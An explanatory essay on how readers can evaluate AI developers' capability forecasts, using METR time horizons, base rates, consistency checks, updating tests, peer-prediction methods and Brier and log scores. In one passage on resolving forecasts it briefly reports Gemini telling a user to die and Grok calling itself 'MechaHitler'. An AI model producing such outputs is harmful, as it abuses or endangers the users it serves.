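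Loss would also have been a poor guide in the years before the break. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet in 2025 alone, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 40% because companies were improving the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in December, also points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

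The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in OpenAI's loss with no matching break in two indices of overall ability, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The ability indices should count for more than the loss when checking a forecast of what a model will be able to do, because they measure ability more directly.

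The trends in capability indices have also changed speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) looked at companies separately and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A reader checking one developer's forecast should therefore look at that developer's own models as well as the best models overall, since its progress may be about to speed up as its rivals' already has.

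*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that such a speed-up may be a one-time gain. If reinforcement learning grew quickly only until it matched the scale of pretraining, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year, and the old pace would then return.

To allow for a break in the trend, the reader should vary the doubling time and not just the final answer. Varying Cotra's 24 hours by 20% either way gives a range of 19 to 29 hours, which leaves out the 40 hours that models have since reached. Running the calculation at both the recent pace and the long-run pace gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty.

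### How far the measure stands for the ability

Suppose a developer forecasts that by the end of 2027 an AI will complete month-long software tasks unaided half the time. A month is about 160 working hours, four times the 40-hour horizon that GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026, so the horizon has to double twice. It would reach 160 hours in April 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in October 2027 if it doubles every 6.5 months, and both dates are before the end of 2027.

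The estimate so far treats METR's tasks as ordinary work, but the tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

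Ramez Naam found a 33-fold difference, at 80% success, between benchmark horizons and horizons for work inside OpenAI, which gives a rough size for the gap. He took his figures for OpenAI from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He also put the best models' benchmark-based horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI. This implies that OpenAI's staff could rely on AI at 80% success only for tasks of about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks people gave the AI may have been impossible, though, which would make its horizon look too short.

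Here is when the developer's forecast would come true under different assumptions, if the 33-fold gap also applied at 50% success and stayed the same size:

| Assumption about METR's 40 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate for the work in question | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| 2.3 times too long | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 33 times too long | October 2028 | July 2030 |

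Changing the doubling time moves the date by six to 21 months, and changing what the measure stands for moves it by 18 months or more. A reader might reasonably give the developer's claim an 85% chance of being right if it is about test tasks, and perhaps 20% if it is about a company's everyday work. Both probabilities are judgements, but the table shows what they are based on.

### Choosing a base rate when there is no trend

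Some forecasts concern things that nobody measures. Suppose a developer says that by the end of 2029 an AI will have run a profitable company for a year without human help, and none has done so yet. The reader can use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before.

If the event has never happened, counting past successes gives a rate of zero, which is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by assuming that, before any evidence came in, every yearly rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After $n$ years without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next $m$ years is

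$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}.$$

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. The last row of this table uses a different class, made up of forecasts instead of years, and treats the developer's claim as the next one in the series:

| Class of events | Successes so far | Chance for this forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years since AI became a research field (1956) | 0 in 70 | 4% |
| Years since deep learning took off (2012) | 0 in 14 | 17% |
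| Years since ChatGPT came out (2022) | 0 in 4 | 38% |
| Company leaders' forecasts settled by the AI Forecast Ledger | 0 in 3 | 20% |

Most of the 70 years since 1956 are weak evidence, because nobody in those years had a system that could have attempted the task. A year should count only if someone had a realistic chance of succeeding. That favours starting the count late, but with a short record the estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption. With no record at all, the formula would give a 75% chance over three years, which nobody should take seriously. The ledger's reference class has a different fault, since the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

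A good reference class contains cases that could have succeeded or failed for the same reasons as the forecast, including failures that people have forgotten. As with the correction factors for experts, the reader should choose two or three classes before working out what they imply. The range here, from 4% to 38%, is wide but still useful, because a developer who says 90% would need evidence that these classes leave out, and the reader can ask what it is.

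### Reading a gap between the two estimates

If the reader's estimate is 30% and the developer's is 80%, it is best to check the definitions first, because that takes the least effort. If the developer means the horizon at 50% success and the reader assumed 80% success, GPT-5's figures suggest that the two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5. That is about two and a half doublings, or ten months at a doubling time of four months. The gap between horizons on test tasks and on everyday work can be even larger.

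If the definitions match, either the developer or the reader may have made an error. The reader can work backwards from the developer's promise to the growth rate it requires. Reaching a 160-hour horizon by March 2027, starting from 40 hours in September 2026, requires a doubling every three months, which is a little faster than METR's latest figure and quite possible. Reaching it by January 2027 requires a doubling every two months, a pace that METR's estimates have suggested only briefly, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The reader's own inputs need the same check, and a forecast from an expert panel can help show which of the two estimates is unusual.

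The remaining explanation for a gap is inside information. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. An OpenAI employee who forecast rapid progress that spring could have been right for a reason no outsider could have found in public data. Some gaps will stay unexplained because companies can keep evidence from the public even when they let someone examine it. Anthropic did this with most of the evidence METR found most informative in its October assessment.

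However, an optimistic developer with no inside information would produce the same gap between its forecast and the reader's. The reader should move towards the developer's number only as far as the developer's motives and track record justify. If the reader's estimate is 30%, the developer's is 80%, and the reader trusts the developer's judgement as much as their own, they could settle on 57%, the midpoint in log-odds.

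Close agreement needs checking too. If the developer and the reader both extended METR's chart, their agreement adds no evidence that the trend will continue.

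## Testing the forecast before its date arrives

If a developer gives a forecast an 80% chance of coming true and a reader gives it 30%, it may take years to learn who was closer. Until then, the reader can check whether the developer's forecasts contradict each other, track how they change, watch for events that should happen before the predicted one, and compare the forecasts with other people's.

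### Contradictions between forecasts

Suppose a developer sees a 60% chance that by 2029 AI will do all of its research, programming included, and a 40% chance that by then AI will do all of its programming. AI can't do all the research without doing the programming, so the research milestone can't be the more likely one. If the developer will bet at its own odds, anyone can take its money without knowing a thing about AI. The bettor sells the developer a ticket that pays $1 if AI does all the research, for 60 cents, and buys from it a ticket that pays $1 if AI does all the programming, for 40 cents. That puts the bettor 20 cents ahead, whatever happens next:

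| What AI does by 2029 | Bettor pays out | Bettor collects | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0.20 |
| All the programming but not all the research | $0 | $1 | $1.20 |
| All the research | $1 | $1 | $0.20 |

Small contradictions may only be rounding, so it helps to measure their size. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They imagine an automatic bookmaker that starts from the forecaster's probabilities and shifts its prices as people bet, which keeps the profit small. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $q$, the score is

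$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

The score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score 0.01, the threshold the team chose for failing the check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, because 1% and 11% imply very different betting odds. The same method gives the developer's 60% and 40% a score of about 0.04, four times the threshold.

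The team tried ten checks of this kind on language models, asking each model about related events separately. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite. Models whose answers contradicted each other less also tended to forecast better. Across all ten checks, the correlation between the size of a model's contradictions and its Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles.

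Two checks on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations. The simpler one had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. A developer would fail it by giving a 50% chance that its next training run succeeds, an 80% chance that the new model automates programming if the run succeeds, and a 60% chance of both. The last figure should be 40%, which is 80% of 50%. Developers seldom publish conditional probabilities, so it is worth asking for them.

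Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, it did better on the checks they had adjusted for but was not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. A company can also make its forecasts consistent before publishing them, which the models could not do. A lack of contradictions is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's forecasts are accurate. A contradiction does prove that at least one number is wrong, though not which one.

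### How much a forecast should move

Coherence also limits how a forecast can change over time. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today, so today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this into a test of whether people change their minds too much.

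Let $p$ be today's probability and $p'$ the next one. Because $p'$ averages out at $p$,

$$E[(p'-p)^2] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E[p'(1-p')].$$

The left side is the expected movement, where movement means the squared change in the forecast. The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. So a coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the total expected movement over the whole period equals the starting value of $p(1-p)$.

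For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average of these two equally likely results is 0.1875, which matches the expected movement.

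Now take a developer who gives some ability a 30% chance, then 60%, then 20%, then 70%, after which the ability arrives. The movement is

$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.59,$$

compared with an expected 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The developer seems to be overreacting to each piece of news, but the evidence is weak. Movement is never negative, so if it reached 0.59 more than 36% of the time, its average would be above 0.21 (0.21 / 0.59 = 0.36). This argument is called Markov's inequality. It allows a perfectly coherent forecaster to move this much up to 36% of the time.

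To reject coherence at the 5% level with this argument, we would need a movement of 4.2. Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit, about 2.5 for a forecast that starts at 30%. Even a movement of 2.5 would take 16 swings of 40 percentage points each.

Too little movement can't show that a single forecaster is updating wrongly. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe improves his chances slightly, so an observer's forecast can rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no movement. A forecast that a long training run will finish without a serious fault could rise in the same way.

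The test is much stronger when it covers many forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's data, which cover nearly 300 events and more than 3,000 people, forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others. Prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

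The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has documented its changes of mind in unusual detail. It lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given over the years for AGI, by which they mean AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. It has published three updates since that list.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2025 | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 |
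| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI in 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI in December 2030 | AGI in January 2035 |
| April 2026 | automated coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | a similar shift |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier dates | slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | the same |

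The April row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would lay off all its software engineers rather than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then made the sharpest change. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

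The dates moved later for a year and then earlier again. Nobody can tell from this table whether that was overreaction, because the formula for movement needs the probability of one event by one fixed date, and these are median dates for several events. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no series of expected values, such as expected dates, can be ruled out as incoherent without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A three-year shift that is large for someone who had been sure to within a year is trivial for someone whose range covered half a century.

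Another problem with medians is that a coherent forecaster can know in advance which way theirs will drift. Imagine someone who always gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next year, if it hasn't arrived already. Their median is always about three years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes. This forecaster hasn't contradicted themselves, though people mock forecasters for such shifts. Ten years without AGI would still count against them, because they gave that only an 11% chance.

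The published figures allow a rough calculation for one fixed event, AGI before 2028. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so he gave this at least about a 50% chance. His later medians put it below 50%. In November 2026 the authors gave it between 35% and 65%. If we take 50% for both ends and assume that he dropped to 20% in between, the movement so far is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Going from 50% to a final answer will add 0.25, for a total of 0.43 against an expected 0.25. A coherent forecaster could move that much up to 58% of the time. Even if his low point had been close to zero, that limit would still be about 33%. The reversal alone therefore does not prove bad judgement.

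Another simple rule, useful for large shifts in one direction, is that a coherent forecast that starts at $p$ has at most a $p/q$ chance of ever climbing to $q$. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI a little more than a 10% chance by 2036, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035. If transformative AI and AGI are treated as the same milestone, his probability of reaching it by 2036 rose from about 10% to at least 50%, which should happen to a coherent forecaster at most about one time in five.

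The most damaging evidence against the group's method was a single result. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the version of their model that predicted the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They agree that their model was wrong. But the 1.7 depends on two rough estimates. At the bottom of METR's range, the overall pace would be 1.3 times the old one and AI's contribution only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

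Readers also need to compare the same statistic from each forecast. When AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had delayed its prediction. The group complained that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with new medians. In April 2025, the scenario's year, 2027, was the most likely one, while Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

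Forecasts would be easier to test before their dates arrive if forecasters answered the same question repeatedly. If every three months a developer stated its probability that AI would have a particular ability by a particular date, outsiders would soon have a series of forecasts they could test.

### Events that should come first

If a forecast for 2028 is right, some things should probably happen in 2027. When one of them happens, how much a reader should change their confidence in the forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the forecast is right divided by its probability if the forecast is wrong. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds that the forecast is right by this ratio gives the new odds.

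Take a reader who gives a 30% chance to a developer's forecast that AI will handle month-long software projects by the end of 2028. The probabilities here are invented:

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance if the forecast is right | Chance if it is wrong | Reader's 30% if it happens | Reader's 30% if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The record on a popular coding test rises | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
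| The developer's staff routinely hand week-long tasks to AI | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| An AI completes one month-long project in a public trial | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |

A new record on the coding test would provide almost no evidence, because it would probably happen whether or not the forecast is right. The public trial would be very strong evidence if it succeeded and weak evidence if it didn't. In every row, the estimates after the two possible results, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the starting estimate of 30%. A reader who would raise their estimate after good news but not lower it after bad news breaks this rule. Paleka and colleagues also used it as one of their checks.

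A good indicator is one for which the developer and its critics predict different results. Benchmarks often fail this requirement because both sides may predict the same rise in scores, which then can't settle their disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people may expect human-level AI to take longer without expecting slower benchmark progress, because they think benchmarks are a weaker measure of real ability.

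Writing down the probabilities before the event also helps. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A reader who judges the evidence only afterwards is therefore likely to make too much of a new benchmark record and too little of a real surprise.

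#### Indicators for Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 but, apart from Amodei's remarks about code, published no forecasts of what should happen on the way. Redwood Research therefore constructed some in autumn 2025. It took the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and compressed it so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks at the AI company that AI usually completes |
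| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does nearly all research engineering | |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. It put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6% and said it would raise this to perhaps 15% if the June indicators appeared.

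That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.8, which seems small for such dramatic events. If powerful AI could arrive only if the June indicators appeared first, Redwood's figures would imply a 40% chance of those indicators (0.06 / 0.15), yet Redwood expected far slower progress. It must have thought that powerful AI could also arrive without them, and it did mention a possible sudden breakthrough. If it gave the June indicators a 10% chance, their failure to appear should have lowered its 6% forecast only to 5%. These were quick guesses, and even an impressive indicator can be weak evidence about an unlikely event.

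We can now compare the September row with what happened, and the two columns lead to opposite conclusions. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours. Redwood assumed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks are about half as long, which gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is well ahead of what Redwood expected but far short of the many months in the table. However, Redwood also guessed that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, which is the speed-up Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate. Taken literally, this would mean Anthropic's engineers were working about ten times as fast, beyond the fivefold speed-up in the table.

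The contradiction probably comes from the conversions, since neither column was measured directly. AI might speed up research in ways other than making engineers faster, and METR's range for the overall pace was wide. It seems reasonable to give Anthropic's forecast a probability above Redwood's original 6% but still much less than 50%, because its deadline is so close and AI still fails at long tasks.

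#### Late indicators and mixed ones

An indicator that hasn't appeared by its expected date may only be late. In August 2025, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year. If they had been right, METR's time horizon might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. Kokotajlo broadly agreed after discussing it with him, and gave the end of 2029 as his median. Six months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo began moving his dates earlier again.

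Indicators can also conflict because a scenario is right about some things and wrong about others. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what they would watch in 2026 to see whether *AI 2027* was on schedule. Revenue was on schedule. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by July, so the larger of them was already at or near $55 billion. But AI was behind schedule on long tasks. The scenario's pace implied a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of the year. Naam's estimate for September was 26.7 hours, which would have to double more than twice in four months.

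The simplest way to turn such results into a new date is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the relative pace of progress. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario came out, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives late 2027. The same calculation for December 2027 gives mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. In November the group judged that the speedup of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so the pace measured over one year was a poor guide to the pace over the next.

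Forecasters with a simulation can be more precise. They can apply Bayes' rule by computer, keeping only the simulated futures that match an observation. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model and kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because this ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth. The method is weak here because the model had given the futures they kept a very low probability, so the results depend on a part of the model that they had little reason to refine.

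### Asking people to predict each other

For questions with no nearby events to watch, researchers have tried to reward forecasters without knowing the answer, by comparing their forecasts with one another.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person tries to predict the median forecast of the other group, and those who come closest win prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully and get close to the truth, the best prediction they can make of its median is their own best guess about the truth.

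The argument can fail if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Suppose three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues show that agreeing on zero stops working if at least one person always does the research and the others know it, which is why they recruit people with good forecasting records.

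They tested the method on 1,284 people, who predicted things such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about three and a half weeks ahead. They promised some participants prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that nobody would score their forecasts. On the main measure, lower scores are better:

| How participants could win a prize | Median score |
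| --- | --- |
| Being accurate | −0.53 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| By lottery | −0.34 |

On a second measure, which accounted for the whole range each person gave, people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel. So people seem to try about as hard when predicting a good panel as when predicting the truth, at least on short-range questions.

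Two teams can agree closely and still both forecast far too low. In another study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated, without speaking to each other, how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true number was just under 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

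This supports the main objection to the method, that it rewards agreement. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%. The method also discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This helps with an obscure article in a foreign language, but not with a developer's unreleased test results, which no outsider can find.

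Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range questions that are hard to score in the usual way. A reader could use it to learn what careful outsiders believe about a developer's claim. If the outsiders say 20% and the developer says 80%, the developer needs private evidence to justify the gap, unless the outsiders have all made the same mistake.

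#### Rewarding unpopular answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a method that doesn't favour the majority. Everyone gives their own answer and also predicts how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form, the score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{share that people predicted}}.$$

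Suppose a company asks its staff whether a new model could replace a junior colleague. On average they predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes answer then scores ln(30/15), or 0.69, and a no answer scores ln(70/85), or −0.19, even though most staff said no. Staff also earn points for accurately predicting the share who give each answer.

This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the model could replace a junior colleague will usually expect more people to share that belief than a doubter would. They should therefore expect yes to be more common than the group predicts, which makes yes their best answer even if they know they are in the minority. Prelec proves that truthful answers have the highest expected score, but the proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and reason correctly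 from what they know.

A question of this kind could have improved Anthropic's February survey, in which staff may have felt pressure to give the reassuring answer, though sixteen people would be too few for the scores to mean much. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects that apply it to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. The objection about agreement is weaker here than for reciprocal scoring, but honest answers can still be wrong, for example if most of a company's staff overrate their model.

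### When two forecasters disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two people who disagree about the probability of a single event can make progress toward settling it if each has a method that produces many forecasts. Wherever the two methods disagree substantially, the two people can use data to prove at least one method wrong and improve it.

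Say a developer and a sceptic each predict whether an AI will complete various software tasks. They pick out 100 tasks on which the developer's forecasts are much higher, averaging 70% against the sceptic's 40%. Because these averages are 30 points apart, at least one must differ from the AI's true success rate by 15 points or more. If the AI completes 45 of the 100 tasks, the developer's forecasts were 25 points too high on average. Lowering each of these forecasts by 25 points would reduce the developer's average Brier score on the 100 tasks by 0.25², or about 0.06.

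They can then look for another group of tasks on which they still disagree, and repeat the process. Each substantial correction reduces someone's error, and error can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. By then the two methods agree on almost every task, and both are more accurate than when they started.

The result requires both sides to accept the same data, or at least the same way of collecting it. A developer might want to draw tasks from a benchmark and a sceptic from an ordinary week's work, and as METR's time horizons show, this choice can matter more than anything else. The result also requires many cases, so the two sides can't apply it directly to a single forecast, such as AGI by 2029. They could still apply it to the shorter-term forecasts their views imply, such as which of next quarter's projects an AI will finish, and learn within months whose forecasts needed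 correcting.

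## Scoring the forecast once the date has passed

A reader first has to decide whether the forecast event happened, and then score the probability. One outcome can't show that a probability was correct, so the score is most useful when compared with another forecaster's score for the same event.

### Deciding whether the event happened

Written resolution criteria settle most cases, but some events are still hard to score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excluded anything that users had deliberately prompted. In July 2025 xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo were unsure whether this counted, because users had prompted only some of Grok's behaviour.

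Other criteria leave almost everything to the judge. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a page where people bet on parts of the scenario, includes the prediction that the "mainstream narrative" will have moved from waiting for the hype to fade to accepting AI as the next big thing. Two honest judges could disagree about whether this has happened even if they read the same newspapers.

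Two similar criteria can also be met years apart. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A forecast that a company would announce an AI solution by the end of 2026 has therefore come true, while a forecast that the solution would be formally validated by then will probably fail. A forecast that AI would "solve" the problem can't be settled yet unless its criteria state which of the two counts.

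A reader can score a forecast without settling a disputed figure if every estimate leads to the same verdict. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026 the highest estimate was about $60 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported much less. All of these figures were below his, so the grader didn't have to choose one.

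Partial successes are harder to score. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the predictions this yearly industry review has made since 2018. Of 69 predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial ones earn half credit. The scoring rule matters more for the ten predictions from 2025, because five were partly right. Their success rate is 20% under the first rule and 45% under the second. The review's staff grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion, but they publish a reason for each verdict and never edit a prediction's original wording.

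### The Brier score and the log score

Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log} = \ln(\text{probability given to what happened}).$$

A lower Brier score is better, but a higher log score is better. Log scores are zero or negative, though some authors drop the minus sign.

Scoring a forecast by the plain gap between $p$ and $y$ would reward exaggeration, though it would be simpler. If a developer believes that an ability has a 70% chance of arriving, its expected gap is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it says 70%, but only 0.30 if it says 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every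 other answer has a worse expected score, and argue that such rules encourage people to be careful and honest.

To see that the Brier score is proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. The expected log score is $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope as $p$ changes is

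$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is positive while $p$ is below $q$ and negative once $p$ is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at $p = q$.

Honest forecasting gives the best expected score, but not always the best chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues point out that when many questions depend on one election, a forecaster who assumes one candidate will win is much more likely to top the table than a calibrated forecaster. A developer that expects journalists to remember its bold successes and forget its failures has a similar reason to exaggerate.

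The two scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster considered nearly impossible. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives after one developer gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The log score is therefore better at separating a developer that took a small risk seriously from one that dismissed it. However, if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the log score is minus infinity, and so is any average that includes it.

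### Comparing the developer with a rival

Suppose a developer gave an event an 80% chance and an independent forecaster gave it 30%. The likelihood ratio is one forecaster's probability for what happened divided by the other's.

| | Developer's Brier score | Rival's Brier score | Developer's log score | Rival's log score | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.22 | −1.20 | 2.7 to 1 for the developer |
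| It does not | 0.64 | 0.09 | −1.61 | −0.36 | 3.5 to 1 for the rival |

The likelihood ratio contains the same information as the gap between the log scores. If the event happens, the gap is 0.98, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{0.98}$, or about 2.7. A reader who was sure that one of the two probabilities was right, and thought each equally likely to be the right one, would then be 73% confident in the developer's number. If the event didn't happen, the same reader would be 78% confident in the rival's.

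The worse forecaster can easily get the better score. Suppose a developer gives a capability an 80% chance of arriving by the date, and a rival gives it 30%. The rival will still score better 20% of the time if the true chance was 80%, and the developer will score better 30% of the time if it was 30%.

Scores can mislead even when they cover seven events. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sets of forecasts for the 2019 World Series, in which the Washington Nationals won four baseball games and lost three. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas bookmakers both had average Brier scores of 0.30, where lower is better. An invented fan who gave the Nationals at least a 60% chance in every game would have scored 0.27, and someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The paper also compares FiveThirtyEight with the bookmakers over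 25,165 games, using a method that makes no assumptions about how the results arise. The bookmakers were better, but it took about 10,000 games to be 95% confident of that.

If the event only partly happened, the reader can score each forecast as if the event happened and as if it didn't, then take a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, the developer scores 0.34 and the rival 0.29 (lower is better). The developer comes out ahead only if "it happened" gets more than 55% of the weight, the midpoint between the two forecasts. When reasonable weights fall on both sides of that midpoint, leaving the comparison undecided is more honest than announcing a winner.

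### Reading the ratio as winnings

*Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices at which anyone may bet. A critic risks some money, usually imaginary, and the factor by which it grows measures the evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention, and that a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

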